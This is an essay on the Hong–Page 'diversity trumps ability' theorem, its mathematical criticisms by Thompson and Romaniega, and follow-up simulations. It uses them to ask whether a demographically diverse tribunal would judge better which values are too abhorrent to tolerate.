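# Diversity Trumps Ability and the Case for Diverse Bodies to Judge Values

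## What it would mean for a diverse body to judge values better

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, proved mathematically that under stated conditions a randomly drawn group outperforms a group of the best individual problem solvers. This result, the Hong–Page theorem, is usually summarized as "diversity trumps ability". The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, used it to argue that more inclusive assemblies should make smarter decisions than select ones. A further, related claim is that a body of mixed sex, ethnicity, nationality or culture would be better at judging which values are abhorrent.

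That further claim matters wherever people with rival values have to divide something, such as a public budget, a territory or, in some recent philosophical writing, the long-term future of humanity. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the basic reason to divide it, which is that agents competing for power may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, imagines a bargain in which people with common-sense ideals turn the Milky Way into their utopia, total utilitarians (who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible) take the other reachable galaxies, and each side gets nearly everything it hoped for. The essay also warns that under majority rule the larger group could ban things a minority prizes, even when the larger group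 cares little about them.

A settlement like this among people who disagree cannot include everybody. If one party wants its share in order to run torture chambers, the others will want to refuse, and then someone has to decide which values are too abhorrent to get a share. A body with that job is a value tribunal.

A body drawn from one culture may mistake its own customs for moral requirements. In *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes an arrangement in the United States, where the state may not fund religious organisations but any of them can qualify for tax exemption. Someone who grew up with this arrangement might suppose that religious toleration requires it, but to Scanlon it looks more like "a particular political compromise". People can also be biased towards their own period. Forethought points out that the processes that produced modern Western values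 also produced the people who now rank those values above older ones, so their approval is weak evidence that the values improved. Members from several cultures seem like a natural remedy, since one may question what another takes for granted.

### Two ways to go wrong

A value tribunal judges whether a value is tolerable, not whether it is right. Its members may think a value mistaken, even silly, and still find it tolerable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who favour toleration need not doubt their own moral values, because toleration is one of those values. So the tribunal has to decide which of the values its members disagree with are tolerable, and it can err by tolerating too much or too little.

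A diverse tribunal can still make the error of condemning a tolerable value. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who are odd only in spending their own money on making paperclips. He sees no more reason to interfere with them than with neighbours who collect stamps or listen to noise music. A tribunal that shut them out because paperclips are pointless would make this error. Closed-minded views are a less comfortable case. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a Crooked Timber post criticising MacAskill's earlier work, argues that wanting to preserve a plurality of values falls short of accepting entrenched moral pluralism, which would mean tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views as well. A tribunal of open-minded cosmopolitans from a dozen countries could still condemn the closed-minded.

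It can also admit an abhorrent value. Carlsmith gives the examples of sadists who want to use their own land for torture and people who demand to own sentient, suffering slaves. He does not want to accommodate either, but concedes that drawing the line takes work and probably relies on values that not every agent shares.

Both errors do harm. Carlsmith argues that the more differences in values a society treats as grounds for coercion, the more it is asking for either coercion or uniformity. On the opposite error, Forethought notes that many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, so groups that spent even a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. The same reasoning applies to giving a small share of resources to people who want to torture.

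A tribunal can avoid condemning any tolerable value by excluding nothing, or avoid admitting any abhorrent one by excluding everything. Adding members can also reduce one error at the expense of the other without improving anyone's judgement. Each added outlook makes exclusion more likely if a single objection is enough to exclude a value, and less likely if exclusion must be unanimous. Anyone who claims that a diverse tribunal judges better therefore has to show that it makes fewer errors of one kind without a matching rise in the other, or else say how many wrongly condemned values are as bad as one wrongly admitted.

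### Three kinds of diversity

The word "diversity" covers several things that an argument about tribunals has to keep apart.

Cognitive diversity means differences in how people represent a problem and search for answers to it. Landemore argues, for example, that a team made up of a crossword specialist, a mathematician, a poet and a computer scientist is more likely to crack a complex code than five very clever mathematicians, who will tend to try the same things and get stuck in the same places.

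Demographic diversity means differences in sex, ethnicity, nationality, culture, age or class. Three women and three men from six countries are demographically diverse, but if all six trained as mathematicians, they may still try to break a code in much the same way.

Value diversity means differences in what people think is good or right, and so in how they rank the same outcomes. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and Forethought suggests that much apparent moral disagreement is factual in this way. But if they agree about every consequence, and one still puts relieving suffering above preserving life while the other does the reverse, they differ in values. More evidence about hospitals or patients may not resolve that disagreement.

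Landemore thinks cognitive diversity likely correlates with differences of gender, ethnicity, culture and values, but insists that it is distinct from them. She adds that a diversity of end goals would have harmed the joint problem solving she describes. Recruiting a tribunal by nationality may therefore add members who bring both new ways of thinking and new disagreements about ends.

A body that judges values also faces a particular problem in choosing its members. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) discusses the philosopher Sandra Harding, who wants science to include groups it has excluded. She contrasts this with "mere diversity", which would require room for oppressive outlooks such as white supremacism. If the body included people with every value, the values being judged would also be represented among the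 judges. If it leaves some values out, someone has to judge them before the body meets.

### Better judgement and legitimacy

Fairness and legitimacy are good reasons to want a mixed tribunal, apart from the quality of its verdicts. People bound by a ruling may have a right to help make it, and they may accept it more readily if they see people like themselves on the bench. Hong and Page observe that much of the public interest in diversity had been based on such reasons, and that claims about better collective problem solving became prominent later, for instance in the legal disputes over admissions at the University of Michigan.

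Either sort of claim can be true without the other. A coin toss treats both sides of a dispute equally but has no tendency to favour the right one. A small panel of unusually wise people might get nearly every case right and still command no obedience. Forethought draws a similar contrast between procedures designed to give everyone what they want and procedures good at pooling everyone's best guesses about what is right, and expects them to give very different results in some cases.

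They can even call for different members. Steel and colleagues distinguish representative diversity, where a group's make-up matches that of some wider population, from egalitarian diversity, where the group is spread evenly across the relevant categories. Democratic legitimacy is an obvious reason to want representative diversity. Egalitarian diversity fits explanations in which a wider range of approaches helps a group find better solutions. In a country where nine in ten people share one faith and the rest belong to three others, a representative tribunal of twenty would have about eighteen members from the majority faith, while an egalitarian one would have five from each faith. An argument for one of these tribunals may give little support to the other.

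The rest of this discussion concerns the claim that a diverse body judges values better. Even if that claim is false, a diverse tribunal might still be the right one to have for reasons of fairness.

### The argument in three links

Spelled out, the case for expecting better judgement from a diverse tribunal is a chain:

1. Demographic or cultural diversity brings cognitive diversity.
2. Cognitive diversity brings better group performance.
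3. This holds for judgements of value as it does for other problems.

Hong and Page attribute the first two links to people who advocate diversity in problem-solving groups. Their own paper covers only cognitive diversity, which they call "functional diversity", so it bears on the second link. They find it plausible that race, gender, age and geography influence how people approach problems, but they don't prove it. They also warn that groups of mixed identity often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust. These problems could cancel out the gain from cognitive diversity even where the first link holds.

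A small example shows how the first two links might work together. When people guess the population of Milwaukee, those who live in Chicago, a bigger city, tend to guess too high, while those from smaller places tend to guess too low, because each group starts from the size of the city it knows. Landemore uses the case to show that cognitive differences can come simply from where people live. Averaging the two groups' guesses will partly cancel the errors.

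An experiment can also test the conclusion directly, without establishing the first two links, by comparing mixed and uniform groups on moral questions. The test would work however the members think, but the experimenter would need a way to score their answers. Estimates of Milwaukee's population are easy to score because a census can count the inhabitants. It's much less clear how to score answers about whether a value is abhorrent.

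### What could make a verdict better

A standard of correctness is whatever makes a verdict right or wrong independently of the procedure that produced it. In one of Hong and Page's examples, the problem is to design a petrol engine, and the standard is the engine's efficiency. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, accepts that any argument that defends democracy by the quality of its decisions needs such a standard. The third link needs one for the same reason. If a verdict counted as right simply because a diverse tribunal had reached it, diverse tribunals would be infallible by definition, and nobody could learn anything by comparing them with narrow ones.

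Agreement can't substitute for a standard of what makes values better. Forethought notes that polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their later agreement can't settle whether the government condemned a tolerable value or refused to accept an abhorrent one, since the pressure may have produced that agreement. Classifying the case requires a standard that doesn't depend on who won.

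Philosophers disagree about what the standard could be. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so for them the better tribunal is the one whose verdicts match those truths more often. Nobody can look up the answers to check, though, and Forethought suggests that the true morality would probably strike most people as weird, in which case members from every culture on Earth might share the same mistake. Constructivists hold that the right verdicts are those people would reach under suitable conditions, for instance if they were well informed and reasoned impartially, so for them a better tribunal comes closer to those verdicts. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a standard of this general kind, coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a very advanced AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the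 AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Much depends on how the suitable conditions are described, and people may disagree about that too. Relativists hold that a verdict is right only by the standards of some society or person, so they can call a tribunal better when it applies a given society's standards more faithfully. When the parties come from several societies, relativists must first say whose standards count, or else limit the tribunal to rejecting values that all the parties condemn.

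Adherents of all three positions can fault a verdict that rests on a false belief about what a practice involves, or on a reasoning error that the tribunal's own members would admit once somebody pointed it out. A mixed membership probably has its best chance of helping here, because a person who grew up with a custom can correct an outsider's false picture of it. It is unclear how much of the disagreement such corrections would remove. Forethought argues that people who make no factual or conceptual errors may still arrive at very different values through reflection. If so, a tribunal could clear up every misunderstanding and still split over whether a value is abhorrent, and deciding which side had judged better would require one of the fuller standards.

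## The Hong–Page theorem and Thompson's criticism of it

The Hong–Page theorem assumes that every option is already scored on one scale that all the problem solvers share, so disputes about the standard of correctness don't arise within it. Some real problems have such a scale. Page (2018), in *The Imperative of Complexity*, gives as the standard example the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Each option is an ordering of the cities, scored by the length of the route. One search method might swap neighbouring cities in the order, while another reverses whole stretches of the route. Each method eventually reaches a route it can't shorten. If the two routes differ, either method could continue from where the other stopped.

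### The theorem

Hong and Page set the problem up as follows. There is a finite set of options, X. A value function V gives each option a number from 0 to 1, and exactly one option, written x\*, has the value 1. A problem solver is a rule φ that takes a starting option x and returns an option φ(x), which may be the same one. Every problem solver has to meet two requirements:

- It never makes things worse: V(φ(x)) is at least as high as V(x).
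- It gains nothing by repetition: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x), so applying the rule again to its own result changes nothing.

A solver's ability is the average value of the options it returns across all starting options. The average may give some starting options more weight than others, but the weights are the same for every solver and none is zero.

The solvers in a group take turns. One goes as far as it can, the next starts from there, and so on round the group until no member can go further. Hong and Page allow other procedures, as long as the group gets stuck only at options where every member would get stuck alone.

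The population of solvers must also satisfy three conditions:

- **Difficulty.** No solver reaches x\* from every starting option.
- **Diversity.** For every option other than x\*, at least one solver moves away from it, so that φ(x) ≠ x.
- **Uniqueness.** One solver has a higher average than any other.

The theorem compares two groups of the same size, N₁. The random group consists of N₁ solvers drawn at random from the population, with replacement. The group of the best consists of the N₁ solvers with the highest ability from a separate draw of N solvers, made in the same way. Some solvers may be more likely to be drawn than others, as long as each has some chance. Hong and Page conclude that, with probability one, there are sizes N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, at which the random group does better than the group of the best.

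Those sizes depend on the random draws, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the random group wins at any particular size, such as ten or twenty.

### The proof, with a die

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and how people use it. The article also contains a version of the proof that uses only a die. Suppose the population has six solvers, one for each face, and Solver 1 is the most able.

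1. Throw the die fifty times, and each time add a copy of the matching solver to the random group. The group will almost certainly contain all six solvers, since fifty throws miss a face only about 0.07% of the time.
2. Throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty solvers. Each face should come up about 1,667 times, so the best fifty will all be copies of Solver 1.
3. Compare the two groups.

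The random group always reaches x\*. The diversity condition guarantees that, for every other option, some member moves on from it. If no two options have equal values, a move that doesn't lower the value must raise it, and with finitely many options the improvements can only end at x\*. The group of the best does no better than Solver 1 alone, because fifty copies taking turns just apply the same rule repeatedly. Solver 1 fails to reach x\* from at least one start, by the difficulty condition, so the random group does better. Hong and Page let the draws go on without limit to get from "almost certainly" to "with probability one".

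The group of the best loses only because the draw in step 2 is so large. If step 2 made fifty draws instead of 10,000, the "best fifty" would be everyone drawn, and they would almost certainly reach x\* too. Álvaro Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, finds it paradoxical that picking the best should work better with fewer candidates.

### Four options and three solvers

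Romaniega gives a small example that meets all the conditions. The table shows where each solver ends up from each start.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Each start is equally likely. Solver 1 ends at b, b, d and d, which gives an average of (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The other two solvers average 11/16 each.

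All three together always reach d. From a, Solver 1 or Solver 3 moves to b, then Solver 2 moves to c, and Solver 1 moves to d. Solvers 1 and 2 could do this alone, since Solver 1 can do everything Solver 3 can.

The two weaker solvers also do well as a pair. From a, Solver 3 moves to b and Solver 2 moves to c, where both are stuck. From b they also end at c, and from c and d they don't move. Their average is (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1)/4 = 13/16, which is higher than Solver 1's 12/16.

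Romaniega denies this, using the same example to argue that a group without Solver 1 "cannot outperform" it. This is wrong on the measure he adopts, the average value reached. It would be right if only reaching d counted, because Solver 1 reaches d from two of the four starts, while Solvers 2 and 3 together reach it only from d itself. His appendix also allows for winning groups that leave out the best solver.

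The slip matters because it's not very surprising that a group containing the best solver and some helpers should beat the best solver. It would be more surprising if two weaker solvers could do it without the best one, but the theorem doesn't show that they can. As Thompson points out, the chief advantage of the random group in the proof is that it contains a copy of every solver in the population, including the best.

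### The counterexample with tied values

Thompson first objects that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. The counterexample again has four options and three solvers, but b and c are now equally good.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | d | c | b |
| b | 2 | b | c | b |
| c | 2 | c | c | b |
| d | 3 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 5/2 | 9/4 | 9/4 |

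(The values go up to 3 here, but dividing them all by 3 would change nothing.) No solver ever makes things worse, none reaches d from every starting point, and Solver 1 is the unique best. The diversity condition also holds, because all three solvers leave a, Solver 2 leaves b for c, and Solver 3 leaves c for b. But the moves between b and c don't increase the value, and no solver can get from either of them to d. No group of any size, random or not, can therefore average more than (3 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 5/2, which Solver 1 achieves alone.

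The problem is in the diversity condition, which Hong and Page describe as meaning that when one solver gets stuck, another can find an improvement. Their formula, φ(x) ≠ x, only requires another solver to move to a different option. Thompson fixes this by adding the assumption that no two options have the same value, so that every move is an improvement.

Page replied in a 2015 letter to the *Notices*. In the letter, as Romaniega quotes it, Page calls the counterexample "erroneous" because it violates a condition in his book *The Difference* that, for any option short of the best, some of the solvers can find one of higher value. Romaniega answers that the book contains no such condition. The book instead requires that any option short of the best is "not a local optimum" for some of the solvers, and he thinks the counterexample satisfies that.

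Whether Thompson or Page is right depends on the definition of a local optimum, and Hong and Page's 2004 paper uses two. Where the paper introduces the model, an option is a local optimum for a solver if none of the other options the solver considers has a higher value. By that definition, b is a local optimum for all three of Thompson's solvers, so the counterexample violates the book's condition and Page is right. In the section with the theorem, however, a solver's local optima are the options where it stops. Solver 2 doesn't stop at b, so b isn't one of its local optima, and the counterexample satisfies the condition. The two definitions differ only when options tie in value. Page's reply therefore defends the theorem that he and Hong evidently meant, but the counterexample still applies to the theorem as printed.

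In a 2017 note in the journal *Critical Review*, Daniel Kuehn treated the problem as a "mathematical hiccup". He thinks the theorem needs only a simple tie-breaking rule, since a shopper who is indifferent between one more apple and one more orange still makes it to the cashier. Romaniega quotes the note and replies that breaking the tie between b and c doesn't help, because none of the solvers can get from either option to d.

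He is right about those three solvers, but the theorem needs only a small repair, which is to break the tie between b and c. If c counts as slightly better than b, Solver 3 makes things worse when it moves from c to b, and no solver can improve on c, so the case no longer meets the theorem's conditions. Ranking b above c has the same effect.

Romaniega found a similar slip in the uniqueness condition. Hong and Page state that there must be a unique best solver if all starting points are equally likely and no two options have the same value. In his counterexample, options a, b, c and d have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver moves only from c to d, and another moves only from a and b to c. Both average 0.625, and together they always reach d, so no group can beat these two joint best solvers. The theorem still holds, because it assumes a unique best solver, but the example shows how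 much depends on that assumption. An exact tie would be a coincidence, but any real measurement of ability has a margin of error, as Romaniega notes, and several people may be equally good as far as anyone can tell.

### Whether the repaired theorem is trivial

Thompson argues that the repaired theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that the best solver alone sometimes fails, that all the solvers together always succeed, and that extra copies of the best solver add nothing. These assumptions immediately imply that the whole population beats any number of copies of its best member.

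Romaniega shortens the argument further. The best solver gets stuck at some option short of x\*, and by the diversity condition another solver can improve on that option. So this pair beats the best solver, and adding more members does no harm because no solver ever moves to a worse option. In his four-option example, Solver 1 gets stuck at b and Solver 2 can move on to c. The long run of random draws is then needed only to ensure that the random group contains both members of the pair and that the other group consists of copies of the best solver. He remarks that this part of the proof would work just as well for balls drawn from a box.

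Hong and Page had conceded some of this in 2004. They wrote that choosing a finite set of options made the insight more straightforward but trivialised some intricate assumptions and arguments, and they referred readers to a working paper for the general version. Page was less restrained in his later book, where a passage quoted by Thompson compares the truth of "diversity trumps ability" with that of 1 + 1 = 2. Romaniega replies that "if p and q, then p and q" is a mathematical truth as well. This is a fair reply, because we can be certain that a conclusion follows from some conditions without knowing whether a real committee meets them.

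An easy theorem can still be useful if it refutes something that people believe. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a track coach, who would obviously pick the fastest runners for a relay team. Many people conclude from simple cases like this that a good team is formed by choosing the best individuals. Mayo-Wilson argues that Hong and Page's results show this isn't a conceptual truth, because it fails in at least one model of group problem solving. He grants that their model has several idiosyncratic features. On this reading, the theorem's triviality matters little, since one counterexample is enough to refute a universal rule, though it doesn't show how often the rule fails.

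### Unlimited identical copies

Thompson next objects that people, unlike algorithms, can't be exact copies of one another. Copies matter to the proof because drawing with replacement fills the group of the best with copies of a single solver, and the rule about repetition makes the extra copies worthless. Thompson writes that ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times, which ten humans are unlikely to do.

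Romaniega imagines a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working on a hard problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, they would get no further than one Tao. He suggests that, more realistically, a copy might pick up where the last one left off and improve on its answer, as one person would with more time, or the copies might divide the work. Under either assumption the proof fails, because a large enough group of copies of the best solver might match any other group.

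Hong and Page addressed this in their original paper. They wrote that the identical copies are an "artifact of the finite version" and that in the general version the best solvers are similar but need not be identical. Romaniega objects that the general version also draws solvers with replacement, so it has copies too. He adds that the similarity comes from a further assumption that the best solvers are close to the single best one. If so, Hong and Page assume that the best solvers think alike rather than derive it.

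In the four-option example, with unlimited copies and each solver equally likely to be drawn, the best pair is Solver 1 twice, which averages 0.75, while a random pair averages about 0.81. If there is only one of each solver, the best pair is Solver 1 plus one of the other two, who tie for second place. If a coin toss decides between them, the best pair averages 0.875 and a random pair about 0.85, so selecting for ability does slightly better.

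But the result reverses if the search starts at a 26% of the time and at b 24% of the time, instead of 25% each, because Solver 3 then does slightly better than Solver 2. The two best solvers are now 1 and 3, who both get stuck at b and together average only 0.75. Either of the other pairs does better. Solvers 2 and 3 average about 0.81, and Solvers 1 and 2 always reach d. The two best individuals therefore form the worst pair, with no copies involved. So Thompson is right that the proof depends on copies, but the effect that Hong and Page describe can occur without them, depending on where each solver gets stuck.

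### From the theorem to hiring people

Page's book advises employers choosing 200 people from a pool of thousands, all of them smart, to "seek out difference" and not necessarily take the 200 with the highest scores on a crude measure of ability. In a similar case in the 2004 paper, an organisation tests 1,000 applicants and can hire the top scorer, the next 20 highest scorers, or 20 applicants at random. Hong and Page write that they provide conditions under which the random 20 are better than the 20 high scorers.

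Thompson denies that the theorem applies to any such choice. The groups in the proof can be, and generally will be, much larger than the number of distinct solvers, and the theorem doesn't show how any smaller part of the population would perform. Suppose the 1,000 applicants all think differently and are equally likely to be drawn. A random group would need about 7,500 draws, on average, to include them all. Filling a rival group of that size with copies of the best applicant would take about 7.5 million more draws. A smaller random group might be enough to beat the best applicant, but the rival group would still have to consist of copies of one person. Romaniega concludes that the theorem compares the top scorer alone with a group that contains enough applicants to beat the top scorer. This differs from comparing 20 high scorers with 20 people chosen at random.

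Page's explanation of why the pool must be large makes sense for real employers. With only 15 candidates, he writes, the best ten should outperform a random ten, because the best ten must be diverse. In a large pool, he thinks, the best are likely to see and tackle problems in similar ways, and so get stuck in the same places. Romaniega answers that the theorem involves no such pool, because it never runs out of copies of each candidate, and that the similarity of the best is an assumption. Whether high scorers think alike is a factual question. They may well do so if they all went to the same school and learned the same methods, but they may not if the test rewards several unrelated skills. Hong and Page's own evidence about groups of 10 and 20 comes from their computer simulation, to which Thompson has separate objections.

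The version of the theorem in Page's book also understates what it requires of the members. One condition is that each solver's local optima can be listed, which Page takes to mean that all the solvers are smart. Romaniega points out that a rule that returned the worst option from every start would meet this condition, since its list would have one entry. The theorem actually requires that no solver ever makes anything worse, and smart people sometimes do.

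### Romaniega's opposite theorem

To show how much depends on such assumptions, Romaniega proves an "ability trumps diversity" theorem in a similar framework. His version has no copies, and members act in random order, with each always having some chance of going next. He also adds a rule for disagreement: if one member moves to a new option and the next moves straight back, the discussion ends there.

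The members of the able group never make things worse. From some options they all go straight to x\*, and from each of the others exactly one member can make progress, so the members are much alike. The diverse group has a far wider range, since from nearly every option its members can between them reach every better one. But one of its members makes things worse at one option.

This single fault is enough for the able group to do better than the diverse group. At every option except x\*, someone in the able group can find a better one, and random turns will eventually reach that member, so the group always arrives at x\*. The diverse group may not reach it. Take four options again, with d the best, and suppose the faulty member moves from c to b. A discussion that starts at b may go to c and then straight back to b, which counts as a disagreement and leaves the group at b. Because this can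 happen, the diverse group's average is below 1.

The result relies heavily on the rule that a reversed step ends the discussion. Without that rule, some member would eventually take the diverse group from b directly to d, where everyone would stay, and both groups would have perfect averages. It also helps that, by definition, the able group always has a member who can improve on the current option. Hong and Page call this property diversity, so the able group has all the diversity that their proof needs. The theorem doesn't establish how big the able group's lead is, and it could be tiny if the faulty member seldom gets a turn at the wrong moment.

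Romaniega's theorem achieves its purpose, which is to show that assumptions no less plausible than Hong and Page's can lead to the opposite conclusion. He doesn't claim that it describes society. The theorem also points to a real risk. In Hong and Page's theorem an extra member can never do harm, but in a real tribunal a persuasive member might talk the others out of a sound ruling, and they might never return to it.

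### Getting stuck in different places

Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, still study diversity but drop the copies. They call the copies the "main deficiency" of the Hong–Page model because high ability excludes diversity in that model. Their own model has a list of skills, say twenty. Each person has a strength in each skill, which is the chance of making progress with it on a problem where it is useful. A problem is easier when more of the skills are useful for it. A team fails only if every useful skill fails for every member, and the model treats these failures as independent.

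Suppose each member of a two-person team has two skills at strength 1/2 and no others. On the hardest problems, where only one of the twenty skills helps, the team succeeds on average 7.5% of the time if its members have the same two skills, 8.75% if they share only one, and 10% if they share none. On the easiest problems, where all twenty skills help, the team fails one time in sixteen regardless of overlap.

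Diversity can also make up for lower ability. On the hardest problems, two people with strengths of 0.4 in four different skills succeed 8% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the abler pair, whose skills coincide. On the easiest problems, the less able pair fails about 13% of the time, compared with 6% for the abler pair. Geller and Misiurewicz don't claim to know how well the model fits real life, but in it ability and diversity both help, and neither trumps the other in general.

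Little of "diversity trumps ability" survives beyond the point that members who get stuck in different places can help one another, so a person's individual score doesn't determine how much that person would add to a group. Hong and Page say this themselves, and add that an ideal group would have members who are both able and diverse. Romaniega would say instead that the theorem requires someone more able at the points where others fall short. The two descriptions differ little. In his example, Solver 2 is less able than Solver 1 on average, but it is useful to Solver 1 because it is more able at b.

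Members can help one another in this way only if they rank the options alike, which people who disagree about ethics may not do. They must also recognise an improvement when someone offers it, and not go back to a worse option afterwards. There must be at least three options, so a choice between "tolerable" and "abhorrent" doesn't qualify. A value tribunal probably comes closest to these conditions when its members already agree on an aim and are looking for a way to achieve it. Suppose they all want a rule that permits arranged marriages and forbids forced ones. A lawyer may notice that the draft is unenforceable, and a member who grew up with the custom may notice that it would also ban parents from making ordinary introductions. Either might have missed the other's point, but all the members can see that fixing both problems improves the rule.

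## Computer simulations of diverse and expert groups

The Hong–Page theorem doesn't establish how large the groups must be for the random group to outperform the expert group, but Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation with groups of ten and twenty. Other researchers have since rerun and modified the simulation, so there is now a fair amount of evidence about when random groups do better in models of this kind.

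### The 2004 simulation

The simulated problem has 2,000 possible solutions, arranged as points on a circle. The computer gives each point a random value between 0 and 100, so a point's value can't be predicted from its neighbour's. Researchers call the pattern of values a landscape, which is rugged if neighbouring points have very different values and smooth if they have similar ones.

Each solver has three different step sizes, which it tries in a fixed order. Suppose a solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 is at point 100. It first checks point 101 and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with the step of 4, then 11, then 1 again, each time from its current point. It stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value.

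If steps can be any size up to 20, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different solvers. Hong and Page ranked them by the average value they reached from all 2,000 starting points, and then compared the ten best with ten random solvers. The members of a group took turns, as in the theorem. Hong and Page also tried steps up to 12, which gives 1,320 solvers. Their average scores over 50 trials were:

| Longest step | Group size | Group of the best | Random group |
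| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 10 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 12 | 20 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 20 | 10 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The result is easy to reproduce. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) ran the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes with groups of nine and steps up to 12. The random group averaged 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the group of the best performers, and won 97.6% of the time.

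The random group's lead is small, but the solvers also differ little in ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe, with steps up to 12, the best solver averaged 87.3 when working alone and the worst averaged 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 and the ten random solvers 85.6, so choosing at random lowered average individual ability by only 1.5 points. The drop would be much larger on a real task that some people do well and others can't do at all.

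The theorem doesn't explain these scores. As Thompson points out, the simulation breaks the condition that at every point except the highest, some solver can find a higher one. No solver can look more than 20 points ahead, so every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest is among the next 20, which has about a 1% chance. Each point also has a 1 in 21 chance of being higher than all of the next 20, so a typical landscape has about 95 points that no solver can leave. The groups are also far too small to include every solver, and the ten best are ten different solvers, not ten copies of one. Thompson's objection about copies therefore doesn't apply to the simulation, but Hong and Page can't use the theorem to support the simulation's results either.

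### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reran the simulation with steps up to 20 and got the same result, but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page measure how different two solvers are by comparing their steps place by place. The solvers (1, 2, 5) and (1, 4, 5) differ in one place, while (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) differ in all three. Thompson added up these differences over all 45 pairs in a group of ten and got 131 for a random group and 120 for the ten best, out of a possible 135.

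Thompson then built groups with the maximum possible diversity, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. If diversity had caused the random group's success, more diversity should have helped. Thompson thinks the cause is randomness, since computer scientists have long known that random choices can make an algorithm much more efficient, for instance in testing whether a number is prime. Thompson also objects to calling the measured quantity "diversity", since it could equally be called disagreement among the solvers, and the simulation would then show that "hostility trumps ability".

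The weak point in Thompson's argument is the diversity measure, which comes from Hong and Page. It counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they use the same three steps. Ten solvers can score the full 135 with only ten step sizes between them, if they are (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2). Another measure of diversity is coverage, the number of different step sizes a group has. By this measure, the two groups that Thompson lists differ a lot. The ten best solvers have only 10 of the 20 step sizes, and three of those solvers use the same steps (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. The random group has 19, a little above the average of about 16 for ten random solvers.

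In the 2019 paper *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, the philosopher Daniel Singer based a reply to Thompson on coverage. As Grim and colleagues summarize it, Singer shows that on some measures of diversity, diverse groups are clearly stronger than random ones. Grim and colleagues report further simulations that support this in the online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They built groups by choosing the first member at random and then avoiding, as far as possible, any step size that an earlier member already had. These groups beat random groups on every kind of landscape they tried. Thompson's explanation predicts the opposite result, because this method involves less chance than a random draw.

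Singer's side has the stronger argument here. Coverage is also harder to relabel as hostility, because it counts the methods a group has and doesn't compare its members. But coverage makes the result less surprising. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski 2022) reports that when groups of ten had steps up to 12, nearly half of the random groups had all twelve step sizes, and most of the rest lacked only one. Such a group checks almost every point that anyone could reach. A real tribunal of ten people is unlikely to include almost every way of thinking about a moral question.

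### When skill carries over

The "best" solvers in the 2004 simulation are best on only one landscape. Grim and colleagues list the nine best solvers on each of ten random landscapes. On the first landscape, all nine have steps of 4 and 12, but on the second and third, none of the nine has either. Over 100 landscapes, each step size appeared in between 20% and 30% of the best solvers. A solver's success on one random landscape therefore doesn't indicate how it will do on another, whereas an expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's. Grim and colleagues suggest that "luckiest" would be a better word than "best". For similar reasons, Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, criticize using the simulation in debates about whether democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts.

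To give expertise a chance, Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscapes by giving random values to only some of the points and joining these with straight lines. The smoothing factor is roughly the average distance between the random points, so a higher factor gives longer slopes. With steps up to 12 and groups of nine, the random group did better when the factor was below 4 and the group of the best did better when it was above 4. The margins were again small. At a factor of 6, the group of the best averaged 0.760 and the random group 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

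They also tested whether skill on one landscape carries over to another, by scoring all 1,320 solvers on pairs of equally smooth landscapes and checking how well scores on one predicted scores on the other. Even a little smoothing raised the correlation sharply. At a smoothing factor of 1, 99.9% of the best solvers already had a step of 1, which is useful for climbing any slope to the top. At a factor of 5, 99.5% also had a step of 12, the longest available, which gives the best chance of crossing a valley to the next slope.

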